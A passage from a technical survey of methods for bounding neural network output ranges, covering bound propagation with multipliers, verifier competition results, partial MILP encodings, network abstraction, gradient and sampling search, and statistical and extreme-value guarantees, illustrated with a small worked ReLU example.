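y ≤ 2 − x₁ + βx₁.

The formula is still an upper bound for inputs in the case, because βx₁ is never negative there. The new term lowers the formula for inputs outside the case, so they have less influence on the maximum. The formula's largest value over the whole box is 2 + |β − 1|.

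| β | Bound as a formula | Largest value on the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 − x₁ | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 − 0.5x₁ | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 + x₁ | 3 |

Every row is valid, so the program can adjust β by gradient steps along with the slopes of the lower lines. In this case it could have shrunk the box to x₁ ≥ 0 instead, but multipliers also work for conditions that cut the box diagonally, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and for conditions on deeper ReLUs, which cut it in more complicated ways.

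Multipliers can also tighten the limits on hidden units. The lowest value of x₁ + x₂ over the box is −2. In the case x₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βx₁ with β = 1 leaves x₂, which is at least −1, so the range of x₁ + x₂ narrows to [−1, 2]. The range of x₁ − x₂ narrows in the same way. With the new upper lines, the bound becomes y ≤ 4/3 − (2/3)x₁, and a multiplier of 2/3 lowers it to 4/3, the same value the linear program gave at the second node of the search tree.

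Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program if both use the same limits on the hidden units. As with slopes alone, tightening those limits during the optimisation can give a better bound. The method can also detect a case that no input satisfies, because the upper bound then falls indefinitely as the multipliers grow. Earlier propagation methods needed a linear program to detect such cases.

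The main benefit is speed. In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 questions about a small classifier of colour photos, with a one-hour limit. A verifier based on linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,020 cases per question and timed out on 36% of them. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN took 226 seconds on average, examined about 510,000 cases per question and timed out on 6%. Part of the difference comes from running β-CROWN on a graphics processor. A better splitting rule reduced its average to 118 seconds.

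β-CROWN is also useful when it stops early. On one digit classifier, a single pass of bound propagation proved that 1% of 200 images were robust. Stopping the search after an average of 21 seconds raised this to 70.5%, and attacks showed that the true share was at most 76.5%. On a larger classifier of colour photos, the share rose from 21.5% to 46.5% in an average of 32 seconds, against an upper limit of 65%.

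### Competition results and recent branching rules

The tool built on this method, α,β-CROWN, won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2024, according to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, PyRAT came second, Marabou third and nnenum fourth.

These rankings are based on threshold queries, mostly about whether small changes to an image can alter its classification, so they do not directly measure how well a tool computes ranges. In many of these queries the true maximum is far from the threshold, whereas computing a range always requires working close to the true maximum. Liao and colleagues also consider the queries rather easy, because tools can solve them within tens of seconds and the usual limit is 300 seconds.

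Two 2026 papers tried to improve on α,β-CROWN by changing how it searches. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, spend more time on the first few splits, which affect every branch below them. Before choosing a ReLU to split, their method tries 15 candidates, makes a second split in each resulting half, and compares how much the bounds improve. After five rounds it returns to the standard rule, which looks only one split ahead.

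In the running example, splitting on x₁ lowers the bound to 4/3, while splitting on x₁ + x₂ lowers it only to 3/2, so a rule that looks one split ahead selects x₁. The two choices tie under a rule that looks two splits ahead, because either can lead to a bound of 1 after one more round of splits.

On questions that needed a full search, lookahead made α,β-CROWN between 15% and 24% faster on average, depending on the network, and it solved 413 questions instead of 411. The largest gain was in Marabou, which solved 47 questions instead of 30 in one set of 235. That result is sensitive to the settings, as changing the lookahead depth from 5 to either 4 or 6 reduced the number solved to 36. Lookahead also slows down easy questions. One took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

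*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BMiner, a method that saves time by splitting several ReLUs at once. Bounds usually tighten steadily from one split to the next, so BMiner estimates how many splits a case will need and skips computing the bounds in between. Suppose the question is whether the example network can reach 1.01. The first upper bound is 2, which is 0.99 too high. After one split it is 4/3, about 0.32 too high. At that rate the excess disappears after about 1.5 splits, so BMiner would next test a case with two splits, where the bound is 1.

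Across 500 questions about five networks, BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN. In the best case it saved 44.7%, and in the worst it took 16.7% longer because the estimate overshot. It proved 373 properties, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN. The tests ran on CPUs, so the saving may differ on the GPUs that α,β-CROWN was designed for.

Ren and colleagues also found that α,β-CROWN's bound occasionally gets looser after a split, because the program optimises its slopes afresh for each case. This happened in up to 3.4% of splits, depending on the network. A program that reports outer bounds should therefore keep the tighter of the old and new limits. The old limit remains valid because the new case contains only inputs from the old case.

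Gains of this size do not change which networks can be verified. A 29% saving lets a verifier examine about 1.4 times as many cases in the same time, while one more level of splits can double the number of cases. Liao and colleagues show how little extra time helps on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs. With a limit of 10 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 33% of the images robust. A limit of 2,000 seconds raised this only to 40%, although attacks had succeeded on just 10%.

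### Keeping only some ReLUs exact

An alternative to dividing the problem into more and more cases is to choose in advance how many ReLUs to treat exactly. Those ReLUs get 0-or-1 variables, and the rest get the triangle relaxation. The resulting MILP still gives a valid upper bound and is much easier to solve than the full MILP.

In the running example, the triangle relaxation alone gives an upper bound of 2. Making the first ReLU exact lowers it to 1.5, and making the first two exact lowers it to 1. Making only the third exact leaves it at 2, so the bound depends on which ReLUs are made exact as well as how many.

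*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea one layer at a time. Its tool, LayR, starts with quick bounds for every unit. Working from input to output, it then selects the most important units in each layer and solves a small MILP for each to tighten its bounds. LayR can repeat this pass, and every intermediate result is a valid outer bound. It also handles curved activation functions by dividing the curve into segments and using 0-or-1 variables to select one.

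LayR keeps each MILP small by including only the few layers before the unit being bounded, which the paper calls a sliding window. Earlier layers affect the MILP only through the bounds already computed. This can prevent the bounds from ever becoming exact. If the window in the running example covered the three ReLUs but not the network's inputs, the MILP would only restrict the ReLUs' inputs to [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. It would return [−2, 4] even with all three ReLUs encoded exactly, because it would have no constraints linking their inputs.

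Huang and colleagues measured how much LayR narrowed the range of the correct class's score, compared with the quick bounds it started from. On digit classifiers with 500 to about 21,000 units, the final reduction was between 10% and 80%. The first pass usually achieved most of the reduction. For one image, it narrowed the range by 43% in 380 seconds, and the second pass brought the reduction to 55% after 1,001 seconds. On the largest network, with 87,394 units and a window of only two layers, four passes took two to three hours and narrowed the range by 2% to 4%.

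Liao and colleagues returned to this approach in 2025 with a better way of choosing the exact ReLUs. The older method ranks a ReLU by the width of its input range times the size of its outgoing weight. The new one first solves the linear program with every ReLU relaxed. For each ReLU in the last hidden layer, it then compares the output in that solution with the output the ReLU would really have:

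score = outgoing weight × (relaxed output − real output).

In the running example, suppose the linear program returns (0, 1). The first two ReLUs output 1½ and ½ in the relaxation but 1 and 0 in reality, so each scores ½. The third outputs 0 in both, so it scores 0.

| Input to the ReLU | Older score | New score | Actual drop in the bound if only this ReLU is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 4 | ½ | ½ |
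| x₁ − x₂ | 4 | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The older score cannot distinguish between the three, while the new one is exact here. For ReLUs one layer further back, the method estimates how correcting a ReLU's output would change the next layer. Liao and colleagues prove that the score is never lower than the actual improvement from making that one ReLU exact, so making a ReLU with a score of zero exact cannot tighten the bound on its own.

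The new score reached the same precision with four 0-or-1 variables instead of 24. This result is from one layer of one network and one image, although a second image gave a similar pattern. The comparison may also understate the older method's performance, because Liao and colleagues describe that method as making ReLUs exact only in the layer just before the target, whereas LayR's windows covered two or three layers in its main tests.

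Treating more ReLUs exactly gives narrower ranges but takes longer. In the third layer of the network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, the average width of a unit's range was 1.76 with no ReLUs treated exactly, 1.37 with ten and 1.15 with twenty. The corresponding times were 2.6, 22.5 and 42.1 seconds. Computing precise limits in early layers made the limits in later layers much tighter, which is why the method solves many small programs instead of one large one.

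The complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds to settle the easy cases, then uses the partial MILPs on the rest. The table gives the share of 100 images that each tool could neither prove robust nor show to be vulnerable, and the average time per image. Refined β-CROWN computes bounds on some hidden neurons with full MILPs before it starts to search.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
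|---|---|---|---|
| digits, 5 × 100 ReLUs | 50% in 1,026 s | 13% in 92 s | 13% in 46 s |
| digits, 5 × 200 | 46% in 930 s | 9% in 80 s | 8% in 71 s |
| digits, 8 × 100 | 58% in 1,163 s | 21% in 102 s | 15% in 61 s |
| digits, 8 × 200 | 54% in 1,083 s | 16% in 83 s | 8% in 78 s |
| digits, 6 × 500 | 50% in 1,002 s | too large | 10% in 402 s |
| colour photos, 16,634 ReLUs | 20% in 373 s | too large | 11% in 417 s |

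Hybrid MILP left 8% to 15% of the images undecided and took 46 to 417 seconds on average. This is a very large improvement over ordinary α,β-CROWN, but Refined β-CROWN achieves most of the same improvement on the four smallest networks. Precise limits on hidden units seem to explain much of the gain. The partial MILPs make those limits practical to compute on larger networks.

Liao and colleagues also compared the partial MILP with a full MILP stopped early. For one output of the colour-photo network, the partial MILP gave a tighter bound than the full one did at any reasonable time limit, and it was more than ten times as fast. Solving a simplified problem to completion can therefore be more useful than stopping the exact one early.

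### Merging units into a smaller network

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, shrink the network itself. They divide the units of each hidden layer into groups and replace every group with a single unit. A connection in the new network has an interval of possible weights instead of one weight, and the unit may use any value in the interval. The construction has two rules:

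- The weight from one group to another runs from n times the smallest original weight between them to n times the largest, where n is the number of units in the first group.
- The constant of a merged unit runs from the smallest to the largest constant in its group.

The factor n is necessary because one unit now replaces several. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal give a small network with two hidden units that maps an input of 1 to an output of 2. Merging those units without the factor gives an output of 1, so the result no longer includes the true value.

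With the factor, the new network can always reproduce the original output. Suppose the units in a group have nonnegative outputs v₁, …, vₙ with average v. Their weighted sum w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ is at least n·v times the smallest weight and at most n·v times the largest. A merged unit that outputs v can therefore contribute the same sum with some weight in its interval. The same argument applies to each layer, so the new network's output range contains the original's.

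In the running example, merging the first two ReLUs gives

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁), for any w between −1 and 1.

Its range is [−2, 2]. Other groupings do much worse.

| ReLUs merged | Outgoing weight of the merged unit | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ | [−4, 2] | [−8, 4] |
| all three | [−6, 3] | [−12, 6] |

The first grouping works best because the two ReLUs have the same outgoing weight. The other two groupings each combine a positive weight with a negative one, so the merged unit can raise or lower the output. Both give wider ranges than plain interval arithmetic on the original network.

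A MILP solver can compute the range of the merged network. Multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown output would make the constraints non-linear. But because a ReLU's output is never negative, each weighted sum lies between the sum with every weight at its lowest and the sum with every weight at its highest, and both sums are linear.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on an ACAS Xu network with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 merged units, using 30 random groupings for each number. The upper bound fell steeply over the first few increases in size, while solving time rose sharply once the network passed a certain size. With only two merged units, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping. They could not measure how much precision the method loses compared with the exact range, because Gurobi never finished on the original network.

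A smaller network can also help bound a large one. If their outputs never differ by more than D, extending the small network's output range by D at each end gives an outer bound for the large one. ZoPE can compute D for networks with few inputs. In one test it compared an image generator with four layers of 256 ReLUs against a compressed version with two layers of 128. Finding D also requires bounds on the large network, so this saves time only if the user then runs many queries on the small network.

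## Estimating the range from sampled and searched inputs

An inner bound consists of outputs the network has produced, so it may miss part of the range. How close it comes to the true range depends on how well the user searches for extreme outputs. Statistical methods can estimate how much a search has missed, though their guarantees are weaker than an outer bound's.

### Following the gradient

Gradient ascent starts at some input and repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient. The running example computes y = max(0, |x₂| − |x₁|), so its gradient is zero wherever |x₁| exceeds |x₂|, which is half of the box. A search that starts there never moves and reports 0. From the other half, a search with small enough steps climbs to (0, 1) or (0, −1) and finds the maximum of 1. A single random start therefore fails half the time, and ten independent starts all fail with probability 1/1,024.

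In 2020, Strong and colleagues compared the maxima found by three gradient methods with certified maxima on the ACAS Xu and TinyTaxiNet problems. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step to the edge of the input set. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the input set whenever a step leaves it. L-BFGS also estimates how the gradient changes between points, which helps it choose better steps.

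| Method | Median time | Mean time | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.13 s | 0.14 s | 0.31 s |
| PGD | 0.19 s | 0.23 s | 0.96 s |
| L-BFGS | 0.35 s | 68.7 s | 5,893 s |

L-BFGS came closest to the certified maxima, and Strong and colleagues attribute its few very long runs to a fault in their implementation. They conclude that such methods may often be close enough when nobody needs a guarantee, but some of the gaps between the estimates and the certified maxima were substantial. The comparison leaves out every problem that no exact tool could solve, so it doesn't show how good the estimates are when they are all a user has.

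One large step can go wrong, as it does in the running example. FGSM normally moves each input to one of its two limits, so it ends at a corner of the box, where y is 0. This happens even when it starts at (0.5, 0.75), where y is already 0.25.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many harmful image changes PGD misses. They used their MILP solver to determine whether a harmful change existed for each test image on four digit classifiers, which had the same architecture but were each trained to withstand changes of a different size.

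| Largest change per pixel | Misclassified without any change | Misclassified after PGD | Exact share open to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images that the network had originally classified correctly in the first row, and 43% in the last. Most of the misses were images whose smallest harmful change was close to the largest change allowed. PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to a harmful input, and Tjeng and colleagues expect that region to be small when few harmful inputs are within reach. They warn that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many harmful inputs just inside the limit, so that it looks robust under attack.

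Stronger attacks can also miss smaller harmful changes. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) started from the smallest harmful changes that AutoAttack, a leading attack program, had found for 120 digit images. It then used a verifier to search for harmful changes 2% smaller, and repeated this until the verifier proved that none existed or 30 minutes had passed. The verifier found smaller harmful changes than AutoAttack for 53.3% of the images, with an average reduction of 26.3% and a maximum of 58%.

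### Searching without gradients

Some users can run a network but can't compute its gradient, for example because they only have access to it through a remote service. Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, use simulated annealing, which needs only the outputs. To find a minimum, it works as follows:

1. Propose a random input near the current one. If it falls outside the box, reflect it back in, so that 1.3 becomes 0.7 when the limit is 1.
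2. Move there if the output is no higher. If the output is higher by Δ, move with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
3. Lower the temperature from time to time, and report the lowest output found.

At a temperature of 0.1, the search accepts a step that is worse by 0.1 about 37% of the time. At 0.01, it accepts one such step in 22,000. On the flat half of the running example, the search accepts every step, so it moves at random until it reaches a slope, whereas gradient ascent would stay where it started. To find a maximum, the user reverses the sign of the output.

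Rojas and colleagues define the range problem as finding an interval that contains every output, together with inputs that reach both ends. Only the exact range meets both conditions. Their algorithm returns the best value it found, which is an inner bound. If it stops at 0.97 in the example, the interval [0, 0.97] leaves out some outputs, so it does not meet their definition.

The paper's convergence theorem doesn't close this gap. Under the theorem, the search's position approaches an equilibrium distribution that concentrates on the best inputs as the temperature falls. The theorem assumes geometric cooling, which multiplies the temperature by a fixed factor, such as 0.9, at each cooling step. But the paper notes that the classical guarantees hold for logarithmic cooling, which is much slower.

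With geometric cooling and a fixed typical step size, the theorem fails on the running example. When the search maximises y at a low temperature T, about 96% of the equilibrium weight is on inputs whose outputs are within 5T of the maximum. These inputs fill a fraction 12.5T² of the box. That fraction shrinks by 19% with every cooling step, but the search tries only a fixed number of new inputs per step, so the chance that it has tried any of these inputs falls towards zero. If the theorem held, that chance would rise towards 96%.

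If the search ran forever, its best value would approach the true maximum, because every proposal has some chance of landing near the best input. The same is true of plain random sampling. Real runs stop at a chosen minimum temperature, and Rojas and colleagues give no convergence rate for finite runs.

The tests are also limited to three networks with two or three inputs, each trained to imitate a function with a known minimum. They checked whether the search came close to that minimum, but two of the networks differed from their functions by 1.0 and 1.4 on average, so a value near the function's minimum may not be the network's minimum.

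### Random sampling and the number of inputs

In the running example, the inputs with outputs within t of the maximum fill a fraction t²/2 of the box. For t = 0.1 this is 0.5%, so n uniform samples all miss them with probability 0.995ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% at 598 samples. Getting within 0.01 of the maximum with the same 95% confidence takes about 60,000 samples.

Sampling can become impractical as the number of inputs grows. The example extends to d inputs as y = max(0, |x₂| − |x₁| − |x₃| − … − |x_d|), still with range [0, 1]. The output is within t of its maximum on a fraction tᵈ/d! of the box, and the gradient is non-zero on a fraction 1/d!.

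| Inputs | Share of inputs within 0.1 of the maximum | Random samples for 95% confidence | Gradient starts for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 598 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 | 17 |
| 5 | 1 in 12 million | 36 million | 358 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 million |

Gradients help a great deal here, but they don't remove the growth. This function has an unusually narrow peak, and extra inputs that hardly affect the output would not make its range harder to estimate.

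*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) proves that similar growth is unavoidable in a related problem. The task is to estimate the set of states that a physical system can reach, using independent random starting states. In the worst case, recovering the whole set to within a distance r takes a number of samples that grows like 1/rⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. With ten variables, halving r therefore takes about 1,000 times as many samples. The theorem doesn't cover methods that choose new samples based on earlier ones. One such method needed fewer samples in tests on a simulated robot arm, but still got worse as the dimension grew.

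A user can prove an outer bound from samples if they also have a proven limit on how fast the output changes. In the two-input example, y changes by at most 0.1 when neither input changes by more than 0.05. Suppose the user divides the box into 400 squares with sides of 0.1 and tests the centre of each. The highest output is 0.9, at points such as (0.05, 0.95). Every input lies within 0.05 of a centre in each coordinate, so no output exceeds 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The same spacing with five inputs would take 3.2 million tests.

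### What statistical guarantees prove

Without a limit on how fast the output changes, a random sample can still support a statement about most inputs. Consider the 0.1% of inputs with the highest outputs. Each sample misses this group with probability 0.999, so 2,995 independent samples all miss it with probability 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs produce a higher output than the largest one sampled. This holds for any network, regardless of size.

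Covering both ends of the range takes more samples, about 4,740 for the same confidence. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* incorrectly applies the one-ended formula to an interval with both ends taken from the sample, which gives only 80% confidence with 2,995 samples. The paper's method replaces proven limits on the hidden units with sampled ones, making the linear relaxation much tighter. But the result is no longer an outer bound, for the same reason that a big-M constant must not be too small.

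Three established methods make similar statements:

- **Scenario optimisation** chooses the narrowest interval that contains all the sampled outputs. *From Global to Local* (2026) gives a simple sufficient sample size, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where ε is the share of inputs that may fall outside, β is the chance that the guarantee fails, and d is the number of values being chosen. For one upper limit with ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this gives 7,992 samples, more than the 2,995 that suffice. The theorem requires the constraints to be convex in the chosen values. That holds for an interval's limits even though the network itself is not convex.
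- **Split conformal prediction** fixes an error rate α in advance and sets the limit at a matching position among the sorted outputs of a calibration sample. With α = 0.001 and 999 samples, the limit is the largest output. The standard guarantee is that the limit covers at least 99.9% of inputs on average over repeated calibration samples.
- **The holdout method** tests an interval that the user has already chosen. If none of 2,995 fresh samples falls outside it, at most 0.1% of inputs do, with 95% confidence.

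The conformal guarantee holds only on average, which weakens it considerably. The largest of 999 outputs has a 63% chance of covering at least 99.9% of inputs, so more than a third of users would get a limit that covers less. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses a stronger guarantee, training-conditional coverage, which applies with a stated confidence to the particular limit a user obtains.

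Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, show that this stronger conformal guarantee closely parallels the one from scenario optimisation, and that the two methods can produce the same set. The holdout method has an advantage when the user counts the violations only after sampling, because a conformal guarantee must then hold for every possible count at once. With 2,995 samples and no violations, the holdout method limits the uncovered share to 0.1%, while the conformal limit rises to 0.37%.

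All three methods assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive. A guarantee based on uniform samples is of little use for a controller whose inputs lie mostly in one corner of the box, and it doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Why covering 99.9% of inputs is not enough

These guarantees bound how many inputs produce an output above the reported limit, but not how far above it the output can go. In the two-input example the gap is small, because a limit that covers 99.9% of inputs must be at least 0.955 and the maximum output is 1. With five inputs, a limit of 0.35 is enough to cover 99.9%, although the output still reaches 1. With seven, the network looks constant because its output is 0 on 99.98% of inputs.

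Adding a single ReLU can make the excess arbitrarily large. Suppose we add 20,000 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9999) to the output of the two-input example. The new ReLU is active only in a tiny triangle at the corner (1, 1), where it raises the output to 2. A million uniform samples have a 99.9% chance of all missing this triangle. Outside it, the new term's gradient is zero, so it doesn't steer gradient ascent towards the triangle. Interval arithmetic always accounts for the new ReLU because it multiplies the ReLU's largest value by its weight, which raises the upper limit from 4 to 6.

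*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions and computes a guaranteed interval for the probability that the output is safe. In the original example, with a limit of 0.9, that probability is 99.5%. Unlike a statistical estimate, the interval would be a proof, but it would also leave open whether the outputs for the other 0.5% of inputs reach 0.91 or 91.

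### Estimating the extreme itself

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate the maximum from the highest sampled outputs. Under mild conditions, the distribution of values above a threshold u approaches a standard form as u rises. If the maximum is a finite value x*, the share of values above u that also exceed x is roughly ((x* − x)/(x* − u))ᵏ for some exponent k. The running example has exactly this form, with x* = 1 and k = 2.

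Even in this ideal case, the estimate depends heavily on k. In the example, 1% of outputs exceed 0.859 and 0.25% exceed 0.929. Fitting the formula to these two values gives a maximum of 0.953 if k is 1, 1 if k is 2, and 1.05 if k is 3. The estimate for k = 1 is below the true maximum, so it would be unsafe as an upper limit.

*Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (Junike and Oesting, 2025) tested the approach on the error of a network that prices financial options, using 100 test sets of 100,000 samples each. The estimated probability of an error above a third of a cent was 0.26%, against a true value of about 0.25%. But the estimates became unreliable for the largest 0.01% of errors, because the maximum itself was uncertain. An output range depends on this part of the distribution. The paper's estimator of the maximum approaches the true value as the sample grows,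 but this gives no guarantee for a finite sample.

An older method called CLEVER estimates how fast the output can change, which lets the user calculate how large an input change is safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes sampling gradients in batches and fitting an extreme-value distribution to the steepest gradient from each batch. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that CLEVER overestimates the safe change under gradient masking, where a network's gradients give little information about nearby harmful inputs. The added ReLU in the example has a similar effect, because almost none of the sampled gradients come from the steep corner.

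### Combining inner and outer bounds

Suppose a short search on the original example finds an output of 0.97, and bound propagation with optimised slopes gives an upper bound of 2. The maximum then lies between 0.97 and 2. Whether narrowing this interval is worth the computing time depends on the limit the user cares about.

| Limit the output must not exceed | What the bracket shows | Is more solver time useful? |
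|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | the output always respects it | no |
| 0.9 | some input breaks it | no |
| 1.2 | undecided | yes |

For the limit of 1.2, the full seven-node search settles the question.

If the user has no fixed limit, the width of the bracket helps show whether an exact answer is worth computing. For example, an engineer who builds a motor to handle a command of 2 oversizes it by at most 1.03. If the extra capacity is cheap, a long solver run may cost more than it saves.

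The width of the bracket alone doesn't show which end is loose. If new starting points keep raising the best output, more searching is worthwhile. If they all return the same value while the proven bound keeps falling, that bound is probably the loose end. This is only a hint, because the searches could all have missed a narrow peak. A statistical estimate can't serve as the proven end of the bracket. The estimate of 0.953 above, for example, is lower than the 0.97 the search has already reached.

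Tjeng and colleagues' results show the same decision on a real network. For one digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, PGD showed that at least 4.10% of test images were open to error. The solver raised this lower bound to 4.21% and proved that the true share was no more than 7.21%. These bounds are enough for a user who can accept 10%, but one who can accept only 5% has to give the solver more time on the undecided images.
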